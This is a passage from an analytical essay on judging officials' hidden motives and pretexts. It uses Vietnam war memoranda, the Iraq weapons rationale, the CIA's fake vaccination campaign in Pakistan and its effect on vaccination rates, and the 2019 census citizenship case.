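Johnson's reason and McNaughton's lead to different forecasts. A government fighting for South Vietnam's freedom should stop once the war no longer has a fair chance of securing it, but one fighting for its reputation may continue a losing war to show its allies that it tried. McNaughton wrote that however badly the next one to three years went, the United States had to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises and hurt the enemy. He doubted that South Vietnam could be saved without extreme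 measures against the North or large numbers of foreign troops. In case of failure, he suggested that officials could publicise how hopeless South Vietnam's case had always been, or create a diversion elsewhere, such as an anti-poverty programme for underdeveloped countries.

McNaughton's draft records one official's rough judgement, but his colleagues shared much of it. McNamara (1965) advised in July that the United States could almost certainly withdraw only on humiliating terms. An excerpt from the Pentagon Papers on the website Famous Trials reports that countless memoranda from that spring and summer expressed the same fear, though nobody else put it so starkly. George Ball of the State Department shared the fear but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought escalation was more likely to end in humiliation than in success, even after "terrible costs".

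Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave a different reason in private. In *Paper by Secretary of State Rusk*, he defined the central objective as preventing North Vietnam from taking over the South by force, and wrote that American troops could leave if Hanoi stopped sending men and arms. That is close to what Johnson told the public. Rusk's paper makes it hard to call the stated reason a pretext for the whole administration, though a reader who had only McNaughton's draft might do so because the draft gave that reason a weight of only 10%. Members of the administration had mixed motives and weighted them differently.

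Johnson did not hide the concern for reputation either. He told the same audience at Johns Hopkins that abandoning South Vietnam would shake people's confidence in American promises, from Berlin to Thailand. His listeners could not know how much this mattered to officials like McNaughton, or how poor those officials thought the chances of success were. If they had known, they would have been right to revise their forecasts, but the memorandum would have given them no reason to doubt that North Vietnam was sending soldiers south.

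### Arendt on image

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt responded to the Pentagon Papers within months in *Lying in Politics* (1971). She observed that most readers already agreed that the basic issue was deception, and she asked what the deception was for. She answered that officials had made America's image an end in itself. They had learned from public relations that "half of politics is 'image-making'" (quoted in Ricottone's reading notes on the essay) and that the other half is getting people to believe in the image. She thought they lied mainly to Americans, especially Congress, and hardly ever to the enemy.

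McNaughton's draft supports much of this. He named four audiences: the Communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public, which had to support risking "US lives and prestige". He wanted the bombing to look relentless and any plan to ease it to stay secret. If image was the aim, the stated reason helped achieve it, because the United States could earn a reputation for standing by its friends only if people believed it was doing so. Officials would then have given that reason whether or not it motivated them, so their giving it was little evidence that it did.

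Someone who accepts McNaughton's weights can still object that a reputation for keeping promises is more than an image. A guarantee that allies trust and enemies fear may prevent wars, and Johnson made roughly that argument in public. A listener does not need to know what any official felt to consider whether defending South Vietnam was a sensible way to protect that guarantee.

Arendt also thought that the officials had deceived themselves. Kirkus Reviews noted her point, in its 1972 review of the book that reprinted her essay, that they had remarkably accurate intelligence reports and consistently failed to use them. An official who ignores such reports may sincerely believe what he tells the public. But his sincerity does not make his statements more informative, just as it did not for the mechanic who sincerely thought every car was dangerous.

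### The credibility gap

Americans had begun to doubt official accounts long before they could read McNaughton's draft. In the mid-1960s journalists began writing about a "credibility gap" between what the Johnson administration said about the war and what reporters in Vietnam could see. Bromwich's *The Evolution of the Political Lie* describes how the military's false claims of progress repeatedly came to light from then on. The Hannah Arendt Center (2011) gives phoney body counts and doctored damage reports as examples, and notes Arendt's view that people knew of these lies before 1971. In November 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, said the end was beginning to come into view. About two months later Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

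The public had learned that officials reported progress whether or not there was any, which is a good reason to discount the next report even if the officials are honest optimists. The credibility gap therefore did not depend on anyone discovering a motive. The driver would get the same kind of evidence by asking how many of the mechanic's other customers had really needed new brakes.

This discount was justified. In October 1966, McNamara expressed serious misgivings about the war in a memorandum for Johnson, *Actions Recommended for Vietnam, October 14, 1966* (McNamara, 1966). The editors who reprint it note that these misgivings stayed in secret documents until 1971. A citizen who distrusted the optimistic reports was therefore closer to the defense secretary's private opinion than one who believed them.

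The Papers also contained facts that reporters in Vietnam could not easily have seen. In August 1964 Johnson asked Congress for a resolution supporting military action, after reports that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. According to The New York Times (1971), the United States had already been mounting secret attacks on North Vietnam, and officials had prepared the resolution in advance. The administration did not tell Congress about either. If members had known about the secret attacks, they might have asked whether the boats were responding to them.

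### Trust in the federal government

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) gives the share who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". The party figures include independents who lean towards each party.

| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
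| 1964 | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| 1966 | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| 1968 | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| 1970 | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| 1972 | 53% | 48% | 62% |
| 1974 | 36% | 36% | 38% |
| 1976 (October) | 33% | 30% | 42% |
| September 2025 | 17% | 9% | 26% |

Trust in government fell by 41 points between 1964 and 1974. It had already fallen by 23 points by the 1970 survey, before the New York Times published the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and it fell by only one more point by the 1972 survey. The Papers can therefore explain very little of the decline, unless trust dipped in 1971 and recovered before the 1972 survey.

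The earlier 23-point drop in trust is harder to divide among causes. The credibility gap and the deaths probably each account for some of it, although trust did not fall in step with casualties. It dropped 12 points between 1964 and 1966, when fewer than 9,000 Americans had died, and 11 points over the next four years, when about 46,000 more died. In the first two years, trust fell 19 points among Republicans and nine among Democrats, so part of that early drop may have been ordinary opposition to a Democratic president who was also expanding the government at home.

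The 17-point fall in trust between 1972 and 1974 coincided with high inflation and with Watergate, the scandal that followed a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters. On a tape released in August 1974, President Richard Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to limit its investigation of the break-in. The stated reason was national security, but the purpose was to protect his campaign. Republicans had a partisan reason to excuse Nixon, yet their trust fell by 24 points, twice as much as Democrats' did. Exposed motives probably caused some of the fall in these years, but they were Nixon's motives for a cover-up and had little to do with the aims of the war.

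Vietnam alone does not explain today's low trust in government. Trust recovered to between 40% and 50% in most surveys of the mid-1980s and reached 60% in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, although Americans had learned nothing new about their government's candour. *Let's play a drinking game* (2026), a commentary in Government Executive, adds that the long decline is not confined to government or to Americans. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that more recent Gallup polls, which ask different questions, found record-low trust in the government to handle domestic and international problems.

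The standard question also measures whether people think the government does what is right, which they can doubt without doubting what it says. AP-NORC (2026) asked more directly about trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in that information rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Shifts this large make it risky to attribute any fall in trust to an exposed motive without checking which party's supporters lost trust.

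### The weapons rationale for Iraq

Before the invasion of March 2003, President George W. Bush's administration said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones and might pass such weapons to terrorists. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles.

Many critics took an interview that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, gave to Sam Tanenhaus of Vanity Fair on 9 May 2003 as a confession. The magazine quoted him as saying that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the justification for invading Iraq "for bureaucratic reasons", because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. Democracy Now!, in *Wolfowitz Admits WMD Justification to Invade Iraq Was Politically Convenient* (2003), called this an extraordinary admission.

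SourceWatch, in *Claim that weapons of mass destruction were in Iraq*, compares the magazine's wording with the Pentagon's transcript and notes that Tanenhaus had not taped the call. According to the transcript, Wolfowitz said that officials had settled on weapons as "the core reason". He also named Iraq's support for terrorism and its treatment of its own people, but said that the treatment of Iraqis would not by itself have justified risking American lives. The Washington Examiner, in *What Wolfowitz Really Said*, therefore rejects Tanenhaus's claim that Wolfowitz had admitted the weapons were never the most important reason for war.

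Critics also seized on Wolfowitz's comment that the United States could now withdraw almost all its forces from Saudi Arabia, a change he called huge and almost unnoticed. Some reports presented this as the real reason for the war. Washington Monthly printed the fuller exchange, in which Wolfowitz introduced the withdrawal as one of the things that were "different now". The fact that he welcomed the withdrawal afterward is weak evidence that the government went to war to achieve it.

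Even in the magazine's wording, Wolfowitz's remark is not an admission of lying. A group that picks the one reason all its members accept has not made that reason up. The group may still have misled the public about its motives, because a reason that everyone accepts may be nobody's main one. Or the shared reason may have been decisive, if some members would have opposed the war without it. We cannot tell from the remark which is true.

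To judge whether Iraq's alleged weapons were a pretext, a listener needs to know whether officials believed Iraq had them and whether they would have invaded anyway. If officials believed Iraq had the weapons and would not have invaded without that belief, they made an honest mistake. If they believed it but would have invaded regardless, the stated reason was a pretext, even though they were sincere about the facts. They lied only if they claimed to know something they did not believe. The failed search for weapons proved the claim false. This gives a listener some reason to suspect a lie, because liars make more false claims than honest people do, but it cannot show what officials believed in 2002.

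In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, held a meeting whose minutes leaked in 2005. The head of British foreign intelligence, who had just returned from Washington, reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", which suggests that the Americans had decided on war before they had settled the evidence. Yet people at the meeting also worried about what would happen if Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, used weapons of mass destruction on the first day of the war, so the British, at least, seem to have believed that he had them.

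Wolfowitz's own record is also mixed. In a CNN interview of July 2001, published by the State Department's International Information Programs (2001), he said that the United States should go after Saddam "when we find the right way to do it". He evidently wanted to remove Saddam even before the September 11 attacks, so they cannot have given him the idea. But he was already citing Saddam's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, which means he did not invent that reason to sell the invasion.

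The public could discount the next intelligence claim of the same kind without deciding whether officials had been sincere about Iraq's weapons. Even an honest mistake about an entire arsenal showed that the government's word on hidden weapons was unreliable. Sincerity matters more for predicting what officials will do next. An honest mistake gives them a reason to change how they assess intelligence, but officials who wanted the war anyway have a reason to look for a better argument.

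### When disagreement produces suspicion

In a study published in 2005, Glenn Reeder, a social psychologist at Illinois State University, and his colleagues asked supporters and opponents of the Iraq war about Bush's motives. According to a newspaper column reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2007), half of the war's opponents thought that Bush had a hidden motive, compared with 11% of its supporters. Some 70% of supporters and 27% of opponents thought that he was trying to do good. A longer excerpt on the blog mparent7777 (2007) adds that nearly three quarters of supporters believed he was thinking of self-defence, compared with fewer than two in five opponents.

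Both camps described ordinary people who agreed with them as principled and those who disagreed as self-interested. The column's author warns that the study does not establish which view of Bush's motives was correct.

These results raise a problem for people who discount a leader's reasons because of his motives. They may oppose the war first, infer from this that the president must have had a hidden motive, and then cite that motive as a reason not to believe his case for war.

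The first inference can be reasonable. Suppose an honest president starts a war 90% of the time when it is necessary and 10% of the time when it isn't, while a president with a hidden motive starts it 90% of the time either way. Two citizens think he is equally likely to be either kind, but one thinks there is an 80% chance that this war is necessary and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. After he invades, the first should think it 55% likely that he had a hidden motive, and the second 78%. They have the same evidence about him and differ only about the war. Some of the gap Reeder found could therefore come from sound reasoning.

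The sceptical citizen should also take the invasion as some evidence that the war was necessary, since an honest president would rarely have started it otherwise. That raises her estimate of the probability that it was necessary from 20% to 31%, a figure that already allows for the chance of a hidden motive. If she starts again from 20% and now treats him as 78% likely to have a hidden motive, she mistakenly counts her suspicion twice and reaches only 24%. Each further round takes her closer to 20%, where she gives his decision no weight, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

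Trust can also sustain itself. Researchers writing for the History News Network describe "inferred justification", in which voters assumed there must be a good reason for the war because it was being fought, and inferred that Iraq had ties to the September 11 attacks. In Bell's figures, Republicans' trust in the government barely changed as no weapons were found, from 55% in September 2002 to 53% in February 2006. Democrats' trust fell from 38% to 20% over the same period. Different pollsters conducted the two surveys.

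Researchers could test whether suspicion of a president's motives causes opposition to a war, or the reverse, by surveying the same people repeatedly, starting before he proposes the war. If suspicion causes opposition, people who already doubted his motives should turn against the war more often than others with similar views on foreign policy. If opposition causes suspicion, people who turn against the war for another reason, such as rising casualties, should begin to doubt his motives even without new evidence about them. An experiment could test the same question with an invented leader and policy. Some participants would read a private memorandum about the leader's motives, others would read evidence that the policy had failed, and researchers would measure whether each affected opinions of both the leader and the policy.

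Outside the laboratory, the most telling cases are people who come to suspect a leader they agree with. Disagreement cannot easily explain why 11% of war supporters thought Bush had a hidden motive, or why some Republicans lost trust during Watergate. A listener can test her own suspicions in a similar way by asking whether she would accept the same evidence against a president whose war she supported. By this test, McNaughton's percentages are fairly strong evidence, because he wrote them in private for his superior and a supporter of the war can read them as well as an opponent can. Wolfowitz's remark is weaker evidence, because people who already distrusted the administration heard a confession, while people who trusted it heard a description of how a committee had reached agreement.

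## The vaccination campaign the CIA used as cover in Pakistan

In 2011, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. When this became known, much of the distrust fell on Pakistani health workers who had known nothing about the search, whereas Americans who stopped believing their government about Vietnam were distrusting the speaker who had misled them.

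### Free vaccines in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA began to suspect that bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad. It wanted proof before risking a raid. Analysts could compare DNA from a child in the compound with a sample from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. According to a Guardian investigation that Common Dreams (2011) reprinted, the agency recruited Shakil Afridi, the doctor in charge of public health in Khyber, a tribal area on the Afghan border.

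Afridi told people in Abbottabad that he had raised money for free hepatitis B vaccinations. He put up posters and paid low-ranking government health workers well to give the injections. He bypassed their managers and didn't tell the workers about bin Laden. They began in March 2011 in Nawa Sher, a poor neighbourhood, to make the project look authentic. The vaccine is usually given in three doses, the second a month after the first. In April, instead of giving Nawa Sher its second dose, Afridi moved the nurses to Bilal Town, the wealthy suburb where the compound stood. One nurse got inside the compound. Schone (2011) reported in *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden* that an American official later said Afridi had obtained no DNA from the family.

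American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian published its story on 11 July. The US defense secretary confirmed the following January that Afridi had worked with the CIA. Free vaccination was a pretext, and this is much harder to dispute than claims about the war aims in Vietnam or Iraq. Afridi's conduct had already revealed the pretext. A doctor who wanted to protect children from hepatitis would have gone back to Nawa Sher. One Pakistani official remarked that such a doctor would hardly have picked a well-to-do suburb for free vaccines.

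Pakistani militants had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. The CIA's operation gave them a real case of a vaccination campaign used as cover. A Taliban religious edict of June 2012 warned that polio workers might be spies, citing Afridi as the example.

### Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's estimates

*In Vaccines We Trust* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimates how the exposure of the CIA's campaign and the propaganda together affected vaccination. It uses a household survey by Pakistan's statistics bureau that covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 and no more than two years old at the interview. Because parents sometimes report vaccinations that never happened, the study counts a dose only if the interviewer could see it on the child's vaccination card.

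Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared children born after July 2011, when the Guardian exposed the campaign, with children born before March 2011, and left out those born in between. Before the exposure, most children who received a first dose of polio vaccine had it within three months of birth. Most parents of the older children had therefore made that decision before the story, and parents of the younger children made it afterwards. The researchers did the same for DPT, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. Measles vaccination starts at nine months, so for measles they left out all children born in the year before the exposure.

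A plain before-and-after comparison would also have picked up anything else that changed in Pakistan that year. The economists therefore compared districts as well, using the 2008 vote for the MMA, an alliance of Islamist parties with close ties to the Pakistani Taliban. The MMA won only 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts. Parents in those districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's propaganda and to believe it. In simplified form, the equation was

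vaccinated = *β* × (born after exposure × Islamist support) + district + month of birth + age at interview + other controls.

Islamist support is measured in standard deviations, which describe how far districts typically lie from the average. The coefficient *β* is the change in vaccination in a district with Islamist support one standard deviation above average, minus the change in an average district. If vaccination rose by two points in the average district and *β* was −5.8 points, vaccination fell by 3.8 points in the more Islamist district. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

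| Vaccine | Children with first dose on card | Change in first doses per standard deviation of Islamist support | Change in full courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 points | −6.2 points |
| DPT | 45.3% | −5.4 points | −5.8 points |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 points | −5.4 points (one dose) |
| All three | 24.9% | −5.7 points | −4.9 points |

All of these falls are statistically significant at the 1% level. For single vaccines, the falls in first doses were 12% to 20% of the average rate. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th. Polio cases also rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of support, enough to roughly double the average. The polio result is rougher because they had case counts for only four years and had to treat all of 2011 as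 coming after the CIA's ruse was exposed.

Among children born too early for the news to matter, the economists found no trend linked to Islamist support, which suggests that vaccination was not already falling in Islamist districts for some other reason. The estimates held up when the economists allowed for mothers' education and access to health care, local economic conditions and armed conflict, although allowing for education cut the polio figure to 4.4 points. The government had not held fewer vaccination drives in those districts. Parents there also became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor, clinic or government health worker, and more likely to have a traditional attendant at a birth. This suggests that the decline came from parents wanting less official medicine rather than from officials offering less.

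### What the design leaves open

The equation compares districts with one another, so it can't detect a drop common to all of them. If vaccination had fallen by ten points in every district, *β* would have been zero. However, in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age looked much the same before and after July 2011. Many parents there must have heard what the CIA had done and kept vaccinating their children.

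The design also cannot fully separate the effect of the news from the effect of the propaganda. Mainstream newspapers and television covered the CIA's campaign widely while generally supporting vaccines, and vaccination fell more in districts where fewer people got their news from these sources. It also fell more where more people supported the Taliban and relied on religious leaders for news. So the hidden motive itself probably did less damage than the Taliban's use of it. However, the survey of news habits dates from 2013, and the events may have changed those habits.

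Children born after the Guardian's story were also born after the American raid in May. The raid itself may have turned some supporters of Islamist parties against anything they associated with the United States, and any resulting drop in vaccination would appear in the comparison as an effect of the exposure. Vaccination fell more where more people knew about American drone strikes, which is consistent with either the raid or the exposure being the cause.

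Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argue that fear of the Taliban cannot explain much, partly because the children in their sample were born before militants began killing vaccinators in July 2012. This argument is stronger for polio than for measles, because children born after October 2011 reached nine months, the age for the measles vaccine, only after the killings had started. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on dates, is that the number of clashes involving the Taliban in a district added little to the explanation once they allowed for Islamist support.

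The measured fall in vaccination also depends on the use of vaccination cards. Only 3.6% of parents said that a child had not been vaccinated against polio, and that share was lower after the CIA's ruse was exposed. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think that parents overstate vaccination, and they found that card ownership had not changed differently across districts. But they did not count polio doses that parents reported from door-to-door drives, because interviewers could not verify them. Some of the children who account for the measured fall may therefore have received the drops at home.

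### Distrust of people who had deceived nobody

Afridi used a hepatitis B vaccine, yet vaccination fell for polio, measles and DPT. Parents discounted what other vaccinators told them too, because a parent who opens the door to a vaccinator cannot see who sent her or why. As in the mechanic example, parents know only what share of speakers are honest, so they give every vaccinator the same credibility, based on that share.

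One exposed campaign should barely have changed the chance that any given health worker was a spy. Pakistan had about 110,000 Lady Health Workers, the women who visit households to give vaccines and advice on family planning. If a hundred of them had worked for a foreign intelligence agency, that chance would still have been below one in a thousand. Many parents had presumably known their own health worker for years.

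A nurse's honesty could not fully reassure parents, because the nurses in Abbottabad had been honest too. They believed they were there to prevent hepatitis, and would have said so sincerely to anyone who questioned them. Parents could judge a nurse by signs such as her manner and reputation, but they could not use those signs to judge the man who had hired her.

The CIA used the vaccinators' credibility but suffered little when that credibility was lost. Any agency in that position has a reason to use such cover more often than it would if it had to run the vaccination programme afterwards. That July, a medical charity similarly warned that medical cover for military purposes endangers people who provide real care, The BMJ reported.

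### Whether parents were unreasonable

A polio vaccine protects a child equally well whether the person giving it wants to prevent polio or spy on the household. Even a parent certain that the visitor was a spy would have had no reason to think the vaccine harmful, because a hidden motive at worst makes a recommendation worthless as evidence. She could have taken the child to a public clinic, where vaccines were also free, though for some families the clinic was presumably far away.

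Parents did have to trust that the vial contained what they were told, though, and officials connected with a vaccination campaign had just turned out to be lying about its purpose. As far as anyone knows, the hepatitis vaccine was genuine, but the children of Nawa Sher did not get their second dose on time because Afridi's real purpose took him elsewhere, which left some of them only partly protected. A vaccinator's motive can therefore matter to parents because it can affect whether the vaccinator returns with the next dose.

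The militants had been right that a vaccination campaign could be cover for spying. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 20% chance that her local cleric really knows what foreign health campaigns are for, and that otherwise he is repeating rumours. If he knows, a scandal like this one is 90% likely to come to light. If he doesn't, it is still 30% likely, since spies sometimes use such cover whatever clerics say. After the Guardian's story, she should raise the chance that he knows to 43%. She can reasonably listen to him more about spies. But the story gives her no reason to think he knows what is in polio drops, and she has plenty of neighbours who took them as children and now have families.

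Some parents evidently believed the rumours about sterility too, although the CIA's campaign gave no evidence for them. The rumours concerned girls in particular, and vaccination fell further among girls. Completion of the polio vaccine course fell by 3.6 points for boys and 9.2 for girls per standard deviation of Islamist support. Fear of spying alone would not predict this gap, since a spy at the door is equally dangerous whether a boy or a girl is at home. The gap could also arise if worried parents were more willing to risk a daughter's health than a son's, but the rumours are the more direct explanation.

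Fear of vaccinators made more sense in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, which the survey left out, because the CIA was carrying out drone strikes there. *Pakistan, Polio and the CIA*, in the London Review of Books, points out that vaccinators went door to door recording who lived there and who had been vaccinated, which could easily look like collecting intelligence. Even a small chance that a vaccinator was a spy would be harder to ignore for a family that believed a spy's report could bring a missile than for a family in Lahore. According to *Eradicating polio in Pakistan*, only 25% of residents in the tribal areas trusted vaccinators, compared with 61% in areas with little conflict.

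### Attacks on vaccinators

In *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, Badizadegan and Thompson (2025) counted 362 violent incidents connected with polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024, though their sources miss some incidents. Attackers killed 359 people and injured 358, including health workers, police guards and bystanders. Pakistan accounted for 69% of these casualties. They report that attacks in Pakistan increased substantially after the CIA's campaign, but they also list militancy, propaganda and bans on vaccination among the possible causes.

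The militants' statements don't settle the cause. In June 2012 Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a commander in North Waziristan, banned vaccination there for as long as American drone strikes continued. He also cited Afridi, according to news agency reports collected by KFF, a health policy organisation. Bahadur may have feared that vaccinators were choosing targets for the drones, or he may have been using children's health to bargain over the strikes. *How Drone Strikes and a Fake Vaccination Program Have Inhibited Polio Eradication* (2017) reports that polio cases in Pakistan closely followed the number of drone strikes between 2004 and 2012. For most of that period, Afridi was not publicly known. But two national totals can rise together for many reasons in a country at war.

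Governments also had motives for the explanations they gave. In May 2014, during a polio outbreak, Pakistan's foreign ministry blamed the CIA's campaign for attacks on polio workers, as Common Dreams (2014) reported. That explanation drew attention away from any failings of Pakistan's own programme. Later that month, the CIA replied in emails it has since released (CIA, 2014) that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the bin Laden raid. Listeners can check that claim without trusting the agency, but even if it is true, the campaign could still have made the attacks worse.

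### The promise of 2014

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Barack Obama to protest. The White House replied on 16 May 2014. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *White House Pledges End to Phony Vaccination Programs*, the reply said the CIA would "make no operational use of vaccination programs" or their workers, and would not seek or exploit genetic material obtained through the programs. The policy applied worldwide and had been in place since August 2013, but according to CBS News' *CIA says it will not use vaccine programs for spying*, it did not become public until May 2014.

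A frightened parent had little reason to believe this promise, because a secret agency can break it without being seen and so risks almost nothing by making it insincerely. The CIA's spokesperson also said the promise was meant to dispel the "canard" that foreign vaccination programmes were spy operations, which militants had used to justify attacks. The statement did not admit that this claim had been true in at least one case.

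No study seems to have measured trust in vaccinators just before and just after the CIA promised not to use vaccination campaigns as cover, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. In April 2013 the Pakistani Taliban had said that they would leave polio drives alone if nobody used them for spying and the vaccine complied with Islamic law. The CIA's policy met the first condition on paper, but Badizadegan and Thompson counted more attacks worldwide in 2014 than in any other year, with 2024 second. *COVID-19 and Vaccination Campaigns as “Western Plots” in Pakistan* (Ali, Sadique and Ali, 2021) described similar suspicions in a village in Sindh seven years after the promise. By then people had many other reasons for refusing vaccines, so this is weak evidence about the promise's effect.

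Some trust returned before the CIA's policy could have restored it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that the fall in vaccination was smaller among children born after mid-2012, a year before the policy existed and nearly two years before the public heard of it. They suggest that religious leaders may have been responsible. From about that time, vaccination teams worked with local clerics who supported vaccines, and carried religious rulings and videos on their phones to show to hesitant parents. A parent who doubted the vaccinator could then hear from someone she already trusted that the vaccine was safe, without having to decide whether to believe the CIA.

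## The citizenship question in the United States census

A judge reviewing an American government agency's decision normally has to evaluate it on the reasons the agency gave. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court had to decide what a judge should do when those reasons do not seem to be the real ones.

The census counts everyone living in the United States every ten years, and the totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids drawing electoral districts that dilute minority votes. To prove a violation, lawyers have to show how many adult citizens of a minority group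 live in an area, and the existing figures came from a sample survey that is imprecise for small areas.

Critics expected immigrants to avoid a census that asked about citizenship. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts predicted that the census would miss about 6.5 million people, and Democrats could lose seats as a result.

### How the Justice Department came to ask

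Days before the announcement, Ross told a House committee that the Justice Department had initiated the request. States, cities and civil rights groups sued, and their lawsuits made his department's emails public. In May 2017, seven months before the Justice Department's letter, Ross complained to an aide that nobody had acted on his "months old request" for a citizenship question. The aide answered that they would have to get the Justice Department to ask for it.

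Commerce officials first approached immigration officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, who declined. The Justice Department's civil rights division made the request only after Ross had spoken to the attorney general. The Census Bureau, which is part of Ross's department, then offered to discuss supplying better citizenship data from existing government records, but the Justice Department refused to meet.

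Ross's early interest in the question is weak evidence of a pretext, since new cabinet secretaries usually arrive with plans. It is stronger evidence that his staff searched for another department to request the question, because they were looking for a reason after he had settled on it, and the first officials they approached do not enforce the Voting Rights Act. The refusal to meet also counts against the stated reason, because a department that badly wanted better data would probably have listened to the people offering it.

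These facts cast doubt on the stated reason but do not identify the real motive. In May 2019 the challengers produced files left by Thomas Hofeller, a Republican redistricting strategist who had died the year before. In a 2015 study, he had concluded that drawing districts by the number of adult citizens, instead of all residents, would help Republicans and non-Hispanic whites, and that drawing them this way would require a citizenship question on the census. The challengers argued that Hofeller had influenced the Justice Department's request, but the department denied that he had. Chief Justice John Roberts did not rely on the files.

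### A reasonable decision with a contrived reason

Roberts wrote the Court's main opinion, but different colleagues joined him on its two central points.

| Justices | Was the decision reasonable on the evidence? | Should it go back because of the reason given? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Yes | Yes |
| Thomas, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Yes | No |
| Alito | Yes, though he thought courts should not review it | No |
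| Breyer, Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |

Roberts held that the law let Ross decide whether to ask about citizenship. The Census Bureau thought that government records alone would give better citizenship data and warned that the question would make the count less accurate, but Roberts found that Ross could reasonably weigh the uncertain evidence differently. The Court also held, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, that the evidence did not match Ross's explanation.

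Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions and judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave for it. Roberts argued that this check works only if the reasons are real. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes him as requiring "genuine justifications for important decisions" that courts and the public can scrutinise. If judges accepted contrived reasons, he wrote, their review would become "an empty ritual". He added that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

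Roberts did not require officials to disclose every motive. Agencies often have unstated reasons, including political ones, and a court may not reject a decision merely because it finds such reasons. Ross could have wanted to please the president and still won his case if enforcing the Voting Rights Act had also been a real reason. But that was the only reason he gave, and Roberts concluded that it was contrived.

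The Court called Ross's decision reasonable but refused to let it stand. It had called the decision reasonable on the assumption that he had weighed better enforcement of the Voting Rights Act against the risk of a less accurate count. Judges defer to that kind of weighing because Congress gave the job to the secretary. If enforcement played no part in his thinking, he had weighed something else against the risk, and the judges did not know what.

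The Court therefore sent the decision back without ruling out a citizenship question. Ross could try again with a better explanation.

### Thomas and Alito on judging sincerity

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. A judge who already distrusted the administration, he wrote, could pin the facts to a board and connect them with string into a conspiracy. Because courts traditionally presume that officials act properly, he thought Ross deserved the benefit of the doubt.

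Thomas was right that the emails are consistent with more than one explanation. Ross may have first wanted the question for some other reason, then come to see voting rights as a good reason too once his staff suggested it. People often find further reasons for something they already want. But even if that is what happened, Ross's statement to Congress that the Justice Department had initiated the request was untrue.

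His worry about distrustful judges resembles the problem with opinions of President Bush's motives, where opponents of the Iraq war were far more likely than supporters to suspect a hidden one. Eight of the nine justices divided by the party of the president who had appointed them on whether the reason was contrived. Roberts, the exception, was a Republican appointee who had already found the decision reasonable, so disagreement with it cannot easily explain his suspicion. His vote is therefore better evidence of a pretext than any of the other four votes for that finding.

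Justice Samuel Alito denied that judges had any authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", as WRAL quotes him, so his objection would hold even if Ross had lied. He thought Congress had left the content of the census to the secretary, whose motives were a matter for politics. Voters and members of Congress can punish a secretary for misleading them, but they would have known much less about Ross's motives if judges had not made his department hand over its emails.

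### The question after 2019

The Court ruled on 27 June. The government had repeatedly said it had to finalise the form by the end of that month, SCOTUSblog reported, and on 2 July officials said they would print it without the question. President Donald Trump contradicted them the next day and soon afterwards told reporters that the question was needed mainly for drawing congressional districts. On 11 July he gave up on adding the question and ordered agencies to share their citizenship records with the Census Bureau, which had preferred to use such records all along. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that the pending lawsuits were probably moot but that the ruling could affect any future attempt to add the question.

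That summer the Bureau also tested the question on nearly half a million households, randomly choosing which ones received a form that included it. Overall response rates were about the same with and without the question, but forms with the question had lower response rates in some areas with many noncitizens or Hispanic residents. The test gave some support to Ross's earlier claim that the effect on response was uncertain.

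In 2020 Trump ordered officials to leave immigrants without legal status out of the totals used to allocate House seats. That December, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the order as premature. President Joe Biden rescinded the order in January 2021, before the Census Bureau released the census figures, according to The Independent's *Census Bureau plans to use survey with a citizenship question*.

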